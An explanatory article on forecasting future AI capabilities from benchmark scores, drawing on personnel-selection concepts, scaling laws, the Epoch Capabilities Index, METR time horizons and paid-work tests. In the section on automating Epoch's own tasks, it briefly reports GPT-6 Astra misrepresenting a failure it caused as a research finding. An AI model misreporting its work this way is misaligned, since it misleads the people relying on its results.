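# Forecasting future AI capabilities from present evaluation scores

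## What it means to forecast AI capabilities from test scores

Forecasting AI capabilities from test scores means using current models' scores on standard tests to predict what later models will be able to do. Developers and governments want such forecasts because preparation takes time, and a model that can break into computer systems may arrive before the defences against it. For example, SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix 500 real problems in Python software projects by changing the code. The best score at the end of 2024 was about 72%, from OpenAI's o3. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that the best score would be 87% in January 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to the research group Epoch AI in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

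The forecast was six points too high. A forecast of no progress would have been nine points too low, so the method helped a little here. For Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, the same paper's forecast was 66%, which was 16 points below the actual score of 82%.

### Predictor, criterion and validity

Personnel psychologists, who study how employers choose staff, have worked on a similar problem for about a century and supplied most of the vocabulary. A predictor is a score known now, such as the result of a reasoning test or an interview. A criterion is the outcome it is used to predict. For employers, the criterion is usually job performance, and the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection* (2003) gives performance appraisals and peer reviews as example measures. In the forecast above, the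 criterion was the best SWE-bench Verified score in January 2026.

The validity coefficient is the correlation between a predictor and an outcome, called the criterion, across a group of people. It is 0 when the two have no linear relationship and 1 when they lie exactly on a rising straight line. In hiring, it is well below 1. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues averaged it over all combinations of one to five common selection methods and got .47 after statistical corrections.

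A test with a validity coefficient of .3 or .5 only slightly improves the prediction for a single applicant. Suppose supervisors rate staff on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the ratings follow a bell curve. Without a test, the best guess for every applicant is 50, and 95% of them will end up between about 30 and 70. If an applicant scores one standard deviation above average on the test, the prediction rises by r standard deviations, where r is the validity coefficient, and the typical error shrinks from 10 to 10 × √(1 − r²). With r = .3, the prediction is 53, with a 95% range of 34 to 72. With r = .5, it is 55, with a range of 38 to 72.

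The same coefficients are still useful to an employer who hires many people. If the employer hires the top tenth of scorers, their average rating will be about 55 at r = .3 and 59 at r = .5, because the errors on individuals largely cancel out. A forecaster of AI can seldom rely on errors cancelling out, because only a few models a year raise the best score and the question is often about one of them.

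### Measured now or measured later

A firm that wants to know whether a reasoning test would help it hire accountants could test all of this year's applicants, hire without using the scores, and a year later compare the scores of those it hired with their supervisors' ratings. This is a predictive study, and the resulting correlation is the test's predictive validity. The firm could instead test the accountants it already employs and compare their scores with this month's ratings, which gives concurrent validity and takes a week instead of a year. About 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses that Sackett and colleagues reviewed were concurrent, presumably because concurrent studies are more convenient.

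ACT (2017), a testing organisation, points out that the two designs differ in the test-takers' employment status as well as in the time lapse. Present employees have already been selected once, so their scores may be bunched together, which usually lowers the correlation (range restriction). They have also had years on the job, so their scores may partly reflect the effect of the work itself. A concurrent result is therefore decent evidence that a test is related to good accounting, but weaker evidence that it will identify good accountants in advance.

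AI researchers often write "predictive validity" where a personnel psychologist would write "concurrent validity". Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took a snapshot of a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026, hid one benchmark at a time, and predicted the hidden scores from the remaining eleven. This is prediction in the statistical sense, because the hidden scores weren't used in the fitting, but all the scores came from the same snapshot, so the study didn't test forecasts of later scores. The average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was .79, far above the usual values in hiring. By the formula above, even a correlation of .79 leaves the typical error at about 61% of what it would be with no predictor, though this figure is approximate because .79 is a rank correlation.

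A high average can also hide a lot of unevenness. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, gave 23 models a set of well-known commonsense tests and eight other tasks that seem to need common sense. They then checked whether adding the commonsense scores to model size and some general test scores improved predictions of how a model family left out of the fitting would do on those tasks. The commonsense scores helped most consistently on two tasks, one about people's false beliefs and one about physically plausible events. Performance on sarcasm remained hard to predict. A test may therefore have good validity for one outcome and almost none for a related one, even with no time gap between the test and the outcome.

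### Benchmarks, compute and scaling laws

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *Large language model psychometrics* that benchmark builders, unlike the builders of psychological tests, mostly want to rank models on a task, and that predicting performance beyond it is not their main concern. Forecasters are therefore using benchmarks for a purpose few were designed to serve. They are most interested in frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date.

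Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training covers all later training, which can use examples of instructions carried out well, people's judgements of the model's answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in both phases, measured in FLOPs, although published estimates often cover only pre-training.

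A scaling law is a curve, fitted to existing models, that relates such inputs to performance. Pimpale and colleagues work with a well-known version, the Hoffmann or "Chinchilla" law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of tokens in the training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The other constants come from the fit. Since pre-training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the law also gives the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute.

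Predicting a benchmark score from compute takes a further curve, because loss is a different measure. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so researchers usually choose an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens near the top. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits a curve of this shape from training compute to the upper limit of frontier models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A more flexible curve looked much the same. Other researchers predict one score from a few summary measures of many other scores, without using compute. This is called an observational scaling law.

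### Three predictions that look alike

The simplest kind of prediction uses a model's scores on some benchmarks to estimate its scores on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the possible scores were available, so they built a method to estimate the rest. Its median error on scores withheld from it was 4.6 points. Two underlying numbers per model accounted for over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. The method did almost as well on 27 new releases, with a median error of 4.8 points when it used only earlier data about other models. This is a strong result, and it means that the relationships between benchmarks held over at least a short period. But all 27 models already existed, and the method needed five scores from each before it could estimate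 the others.

A harder task is to fit a relation on weaker models and apply it to stronger ones that already exist. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tests this with methods that estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a tenth of the questions, using patterns learned from other models. When those other models came from the bottom 50% or 70% and the targets from the top 30%, most of the methods did worse than a baseline that scores the model on randomly chosen questions without using other models. One method did better than the baseline, but their confidence intervals overlapped. That method and the baseline were among the worse performers when weak and strong models were mixed together. A forecaster who compared methods on a mixed sample would therefore have favoured ones that fail at the top of the range, where the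 next model will be.

Forecasting in the ordinary sense requires predicting from today's models to models that nobody has built, which have no scores to start from. Pimpale and colleagues did this in two steps. They first fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. This step extrapolates ratings to future release dates. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from that rating to the benchmark score, which is the familiar prediction from one score to another.

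This is why a good result across tests does not establish a good forecast. Even if the curve from rating to SWE-bench Verified were perfect and permanent, a forecaster would still have to predict next year's rating, and any error in that prediction would carry over into the forecast. In the paper's trials on older data, going from release date to rating to benchmark produced a typical error of 9.5 points on frontier models, while starting from training compute instead produced 19.7 points. These numbers are rough, because there were few frontier models to test on and the two versions did not count exactly the same models as frontier, but the error about doubled even though the step from rating to benchmark was the same.

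The correlations between benchmark scores may not last. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations of why the scores rise together. Models may have a general capability, something like IQ in people, that affects all their scores. Or companies may work separately on every important domain before each release, for instance by buying training data for each one. Under the second explanation, the correlations depend on how companies spend their money and could weaken as soon as a company decided to concentrate on coding and postpone work on other domains. Present scores fit both explanations, so a forecaster who relies on the correlations is assuming either that the first is right or that companies will keep working on every important domain.

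### How far the comparison with hiring goes

The comparison with hiring holds in its basic structure. People in both fields have a measure that is easy to obtain now and want to predict an outcome that is hard to measure or far off. The only way to connect the two is to study earlier cases and hope that the connection carries over. Both groups have to worry about whether the earlier cases resemble the new ones, and about validity decay, which is the weakening of a predictor the further away the outcome is.

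The comparison with hiring breaks down because an employer tests and later rates the same person, even if that person has learned things in the meantime. A forecaster uses one model's scores to predict the performance of a different model, made later and often by a changed method. The nearest equivalent in hiring would be to use this year's applicants' test results to predict the performance of future applicants who are still at school, under a new curriculum. Pimpale and colleagues warned that progress might be faster than they forecast, because most of their data came from models that owed their gains to pre-training, while OpenAI's o1 had just introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Progress was faster than forecast on Cybench but slower on SWE-bench Verified, so a single adjustment for the new method would not have corrected both forecasts.

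A single model's score is also less fixed than a job applicant's, because it depends on the tools built around the model. With a simple set of tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the same paper, while the best public system built on that model solved 62.2%. A forecaster has to decide which of these scores to use.

Models are also few and closely related, whereas a large employer may see thousands of mostly unrelated applicants. The 421 rows in Zhu's data are configurations, and one underlying model can appear in several of them at different reasoning settings. Models with different product names can also be related. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) says that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably all continue from the same base model, though this is unconfirmed. Because their 23 models belong to six families, Gevers and Daelemans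 treat their cross-family results as descriptive only. Counting related models or configurations as independent cases makes a fitted relation look more certain than it is.

Release date also links the models' scores. In Zhu's data, it alone accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Later models tend to be better at nearly everything, so two benchmarks could correlate strongly just because both sets of scores rise over time. A pool of people who apply for a job in the same month has no comparable trend.

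The last difference is that AI forecasters need to predict a level and a date, while most hiring decisions need only a ranking. A correlation is a fair summary of how good a ranking will be, but it doesn't show how accurate a predicted level or date is. If every later model scored ten points higher, the correlation between predictor and criterion would not change, but every forecast of the level would be off by ten points.

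A forecast can also be wrong about the score at a given date but nearly right about when a particular score will be reached. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%. In February 2026 a new leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, still scored only 80.8%, but in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% (discussed under *Claude Mythos system card preview*). Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for January was six points too high, but they were nearly right in expecting 90% to be reached around March 2026. They were partly lucky, since their 95% interval for that date ran from October 2025 to September 2027.

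## Choosing the outcome to predict

The outcome a forecaster chooses to predict determines what the forecast is useful for. A government worried about automated hacking learns little from an accurate prediction of next year's school mathematics scores. Employers have a similar problem because nobody can measure job performance completely. A company that judges its salespeople by the value of their sales misses how well they look after customers after the sale, a gap that personnel psychologists call criterion deficiency. Sales also depend on the wealth of a salesperson's district, which has nothing to do with skill. Psychologists call this kind of unwanted influence criterion contamination.

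Contamination can make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose developers train their models heavily for multiple-choice exams, and a forecaster uses scores on one such exam to predict scores on another. The two sets of scores will rise together partly because of this training, so their correlation will be high even if the models have become no better at the work the exams are supposed to represent.

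### One benchmark score

A single benchmark score is the easiest outcome to check. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has a public grading rule, so two people who disagree about next year's best score can settle the matter quickly. But the score measures only how often a model's change to the code makes a project's tests pass. That leaves out most of a programmer's job, including finding out what a customer wants and writing code that colleagues can maintain.

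Most benchmarks are also useful for only a short time. According to Epoch AI, they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. SWE-bench Verified is nearly saturated, so a forecast of its best score in 2028 would probably be accurate but uninformative.

Contamination usually comes from training on the test or on something close to it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an attempt to check for this using the strategy video game Slay the Spire. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty, but the game is nearly ten years old and models have been trained on a great deal of writing about it. Researchers at Epoch AI had the models play the sequel, which came out in 2026, to reduce this advantage. At the hardest setting, Astra won 35% of runs in the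 sequel and 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a model that relied on advice from its training data would probably have done badly at the new game.

Faulty questions also distort scores. If 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly will score about 95%. Faults of various kinds seem to be common. When Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it approved one, called three flawed and found too little information to judge the other four.

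### A composite index

A forecaster can avoid depending on one test by combining many. The best-known combination is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability score on the index, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score changes on either side of that point.

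The formula is simpler in log-odds, where a success rate p becomes log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale 50% is 0, 80% is 1.39 and 20% is −1.39. The S-shaped curve turns into a straight line, and a model's expected log-odds are α(C − D).

Take two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an index score of 150 is 4.6 points above both. Its expected log-odds on WeirdML are 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37, which is a score of 59%. On ARC-AGI they are 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, which is 72%. The same calculation for other index scores gives:

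| Index score | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

The last two rows use real index scores. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The formula predicts that the two models would score nearly the same on ARC-AGI and only about four points apart on WeirdML. The index can still separate them because it also includes harder benchmarks.

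Ho, Denain and colleagues introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They used no data on release dates or compute. The method can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models have taken both sets.

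Fitting the model doesn't determine the scale. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them, and so the expected scores, unchanged. Doubling the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A score of 174 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

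*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the Bayesian version of the fit that Epoch AI switched to in November 2026. This version starts from a wide range of values for each quantity and calculates how plausible each combination is given the scores, rather than finding one best value for each. It also assumes that a model's actual score varies around the expected score, and that some benchmarks are noisier than others. The variation is widest when the expected score is 50% and narrows towards 0 and 100%. The result for each model is an average and a 90% interval.

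This makes it possible to estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and 99% that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change of method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

The new version's equations can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces any such score with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement value affects the results. Perfect scores will become more common as models improve, and the strongest models will have most of them. Epoch AI gives a model an index score only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, which guarantees some informative results but doesn't remove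 perfect scores.

The index's main weakness is that it reduces each model to one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software benchmarks alone Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in older models. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A forecaster interested in programming or hacking would do better with one of Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity.

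Anything that distorts the underlying benchmark scores also affects the index. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train for particular benchmarks, and that some evidence suggests makers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) do so more aggressively. Developers may also publish only their flattering results, so Epoch AI runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards.

Index scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive. By 23 October, Astra had risen from Lee's 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1 from 164 to 166. These shifts of two to three points are large compared with the five points that separated Fable 5.2 from the previous record. A forecast that the record would be 168 that autumn could have been two points too high or one point too low, depending on when it was checked.

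### A time horizon

Few people know what five index points amount to in practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to understand. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR has each model attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It has the same form as the formula for the index:

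log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Human time replaces the difficulty that Epoch AI has to estimate from scores.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.7. An eight-hour task is one doubling longer, so the log-odds of success are −0.7 and the chance of success is 33%. For a two-hour task, the chance is 67%. An 80% chance corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so the task must be 1.39/0.7, or about two, doublings shorter than four hours. The 80% horizon is therefore about one hour. If β were 0.35, the 80% horizon would be about 15 minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be four hours. The 80% horizon is more relevant to an employer who cannot tolerate many failures.

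METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a four-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a human. The model may take much more or less time, and people often misread the measure as how long a model can work by itself. METR's human times are also probably longer than experts would need in their own jobs, because the people who did the tasks for METR had less background knowledge than a professional would.

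Doublings of an AI's time horizon are not all equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who counts doublings should check which part of the range they come from.

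*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in human completion times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This suggests that forecasts of the horizon's growth are more reliable than forecasts of its length in hours.

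The choice of tasks can also affect the measured time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only about 14 tasks took people between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and that most of these were hacking puzzles or machine-learning engineering. Developers train models for both kinds of work for commercial reasons, so a horizon in that range could rise faster than general software ability.

The measurement is least reliable for the most capable models, which forecasters most want to know about. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. Most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less, and METR (2026) reported in February 2026 that even its expanded set was nearly saturated. For Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter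 Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

Small choices of data have large effects on the 50% horizons of the best models. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that leaving these tasks out cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40% but hardly changed those of most other models. Cheating probably wasn't the reason, since METR thinks the model's high scores on the public tasks are legitimate. The same note discusses random errors in the human times, which probably inflate the best models' 50% horizons. One way of correcting for these errors would lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

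Higher reliability is even harder to measure. According to METR (2026), measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be below 1%. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

METR has since added harder tasks, including much longer ones and some that depend on judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The main deficiency of the older time horizons is that they mostly left out such work, since they came from tasks that a computer could usually mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,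 Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### Paid and practical work

Employers and governments mostly want to know how well AI can do paid work, so several groups have tried to measure this directly. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development and architecture. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and evaluators decide whether its result is at least as good as what a professional delivered. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on six projects (2.5%). Poor quality was the most common failing, and many other results were incomplete or came in unusable files.

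Mazeika told Tech Brew (2025) that agents couldn't automate people's jobs yet but that things could look very different in five years. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort succeeded on 41.3% of paid projects, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the other two each scored 169. Three models are far too few to fit a curve, but the model with the five-point higher index score had about twice the success rate.

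The Remote Labor Index excludes customer service, project management and anything that needs live contact with people, as United Nations University notes. A forecast that agents will complete 80% of its projects by some date therefore doesn't imply that they will do 80% of remote jobs by then.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), another test of paid work, produced much higher scores than the Remote Labor Index in the autumn of 2025. It covers 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experts from each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and judged the best model's work as good or better in just under half of cases. GPT-5 scored roughly 40% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects were longer and often called for video, 3D models or working software, whereas GDPval mostly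 asked for documents, spreadsheets and slides and supplied clear instructions. A forecast of "performance on professional work" that autumn would have been too vague to score unless it named the test.

Researchers also disagree about which occupations to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that choosing fields by their share of the economy is a mistake, because the best models are too expensive for many ordinary tasks. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and covers areas such as chip design, biology and finance. They have a product to promote, but their point is fair if a forecaster wants to follow the most capable models. GDPval's wider choice of occupations seems better for predicting effects on employment.

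A test that covers many occupations can still mislead if it includes only part of each job. Fortune (2026) reported on MIT data in which models had lower success rates on legal and IT work than on the text-based tasks of construction and maintenance. Those tasks are a small part of a builder's day. A forecaster who took the result as a measure of whole occupations would conclude that builders are easier to replace than lawyers.

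In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from their workplace, Epoch AI, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee, one attempt per task and no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models.

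A model can score 65% and still produce almost no acceptable work. Suppose a piece of work must meet ten requirements to be acceptable, and the model meets each one independently with a probability of 65%. Only about 1% of its work will be acceptable. If the probability rises to 90%, the share of acceptable work rises to 35%, and at 99% it reaches 90%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the calculation shows how the acceptance rate can stay near zero for a long time while the average score rises steadily, and then climb quickly. This effect may partly explain the rise on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3%.

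*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November. None met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. This matters for forecasting because, if they keep removing tasks that models can do, the average score could stay around 65% while models take over more and more of the office's work.

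Research is harder to test than office work because success is harder to define. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The task is close to what people mean by automating AI research, but it compares the models with only one human invention, and another might have been easier or harder to match.

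All of these tests have the model work alone. Most people use AI as an assistant, and for them the relevant outcome is how much time it saves. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR studied this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, the programmers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

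Most of the programmers in the trial used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best public system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored well on SWE-bench Verified, so AI tools can do well on a benchmark and still slow down programmers who already know their code. The trial covered a small group of experts on large projects, so the result may not apply to beginners or new projects.

METR published a follow-up in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited programmers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR did not trust these figures, because many programmers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger. This problem hardly existed a year earlier, before AI became so useful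 that people were unwilling to work without it for an experiment.

### Typical and maximum performance

Personnel psychologists distinguish between maximum and typical performance. Maximum performance is what employees achieve when they know somebody is assessing them, try as hard as they can and have to keep it up only for a short time. Typical performance is what they achieve on an ordinary day. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) compared the two among supermarket cashiers in *Relations between measures of typical and maximum job performance*. Electronic tills recorded how fast the cashiers worked during normal shifts, and a short timed test measured how fast they could go. The correlation between the two speeds was only .14 for new cashiers and .32 for experienced ones, so the test was a poor guide to how fast a cashier usually worked.

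The gap between people's best and typical performance comes largely from motivation. Models have a similar gap because their results depend on how long the developer lets them reason, what tools they have, how many attempts they get and how the user words the request. Developers usually publish results from favourable settings, while customers often choose cheaper ones and write careless instructions.

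Kelly and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, measured part of this gap in *Humanity's First Exam*. They collected 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks show the best a model can do but hide how poorly it can perform.

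The comparison with cashiers is only approximate, because a score on a single try already averages over good and bad luck and so isn't a maximum in the psychologists' sense. Some of the drop also comes simply from requiring several right answers in a row. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each attempt would be right five times in a row only 86% of the time, so small random errors alone can cause a drop of this size. The cause makes little difference to the user, because software that handles thousands of routine requests a day has to get the easy ones right nearly every time.

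The right kind of performance to forecast depends on the decision being made. Suppose a model can break into a certain system on one attempt in ten. An attacker who can try ten times, and can see when an attempt has worked, has about a 65% chance of getting in if the attempts are independent. The right outcome for somebody worried about attacks is therefore maximum performance, measured with the best tools and many attempts. A firm that wants to automate its bookkeeping should ask for a forecast of typical performance, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would be useless to it.

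### Writing a forecast that can be scored

A forecast needs to be worded so that two people who disagree about it today can later agree on whether it came true. "AI agents will do most freelance work by the middle of 2027" is too vague for this. A version that could be settled is: "By 30 June 2027, the maintainers of the Remote Labor Index will have published a success rate of at least 60% for a publicly available agent on the original 240 projects, with one attempt per project and at any effort setting." The forecaster then assigns a probability to that statement.

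Each part of that sentence prevents a possible dispute. It names the original projects because the maintainers might later add easier or harder ones. It allows any effort setting, so expensive runs count, which suits a question about what is possible. A forecaster interested in ordinary use would set a price limit instead. The restriction to publicly available agents excludes models that companies keep to themselves, whose results outsiders often can't check. The maintainers must publish the figure, so a developer's own announcement, such as Anthropic's 41.3%, would not count until they had confirmed it.

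The rules should also cover what happens if the measure changes. Manifold's prediction market question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* does this. It uses the highest score Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026, and if the method has changed, the latest official scores count. The person who settles the question may adjust the scores if their meaning has changed, or declare the result ambiguous. The Bayesian revision came in November, less than two months before the closing date, but it moved the scores very little, so the rule probably won't cause a dispute this time.

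Some outcomes are measured too imprecisely to settle a forecast, however carefully it is worded. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her earlier forecast of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, which had a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, contained that whole range, so nobody could say whether the true horizon was below, inside or above it. A forecast of METR's published central estimate would have had a definite answer, though that estimate depends partly on METR's choice of tasks.

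Forecasts of a record score have a further problem, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually above the true level of the model that earned it. If ten models are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will on average be about three points above the models' true level. Testing more models tends to raise the record even without any progress. A forecaster can reduce this effect by predicting the leading model's average score over several runs, or the score of the next model from a developer named in advance.

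## Choosing the scores to predict from

Public leaderboards offer dozens of scores from which to predict an outcome, and most of them rise and fall together. Using them all is risky when there are few models. An equation with 40 adjustable weights can closely match the outcomes of 50 models by fitting their quirks, and then predict the next model's outcome badly. Forecasters therefore pick a few benchmarks or compress many into a few summary numbers.

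### Turning many scores into a few

Suppose a forecaster has many models' scores on two mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks, with these correlations:

| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Coding 1 | Coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | .8 | .6 | .6 |
| Maths 2 | .8 | 1 | .6 | .6 |
| Coding 1 | .6 | .6 | 1 | .8 |
| Coding 2 | .6 | .6 | .8 | 1 |

All four scores tend to rise together, but the two maths scores agree more with each other than with the coding scores.

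Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component. The forecaster rescales each benchmark to a variance of 1 beforehand, so the total variance is 4. In this example, the first component weights all four benchmarks equally, so it represents the model's overall average. Its variance, or eigenvalue, is 3, which is 75% of the total. The second component is the maths scores minus the coding scores, with a variance of 0.6 (15%). The last two are the differences within each pair of benchmarks, at 5% each. Keeping the first two components replaces four numbers per model with two, an overall level and a lean towards maths or coding, and loses 10% of the variation.

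Factor analysis instead treats each score as the sum of a part that depends on factors shared with other benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark, such as the effect of odd wording or wrong official answers. A loading measures how strongly a score depends on a factor. Two factors can reproduce the table above exactly if 80% of each benchmark's variance is shared and 20% is its own. The shared variance then adds up to 3.2, and the general factor accounts for 2.8 of it, or 87.5%. The main dimension's share for the same table is therefore 75% by one method and 87.5% by the other, so percentages from the two kinds of study aren't comparable.

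*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that PCA in effect assumes that benchmarks have no errors of their own. The benchmarks' errors therefore end up in the components, which may then predict a benchmark outside the original set less well.

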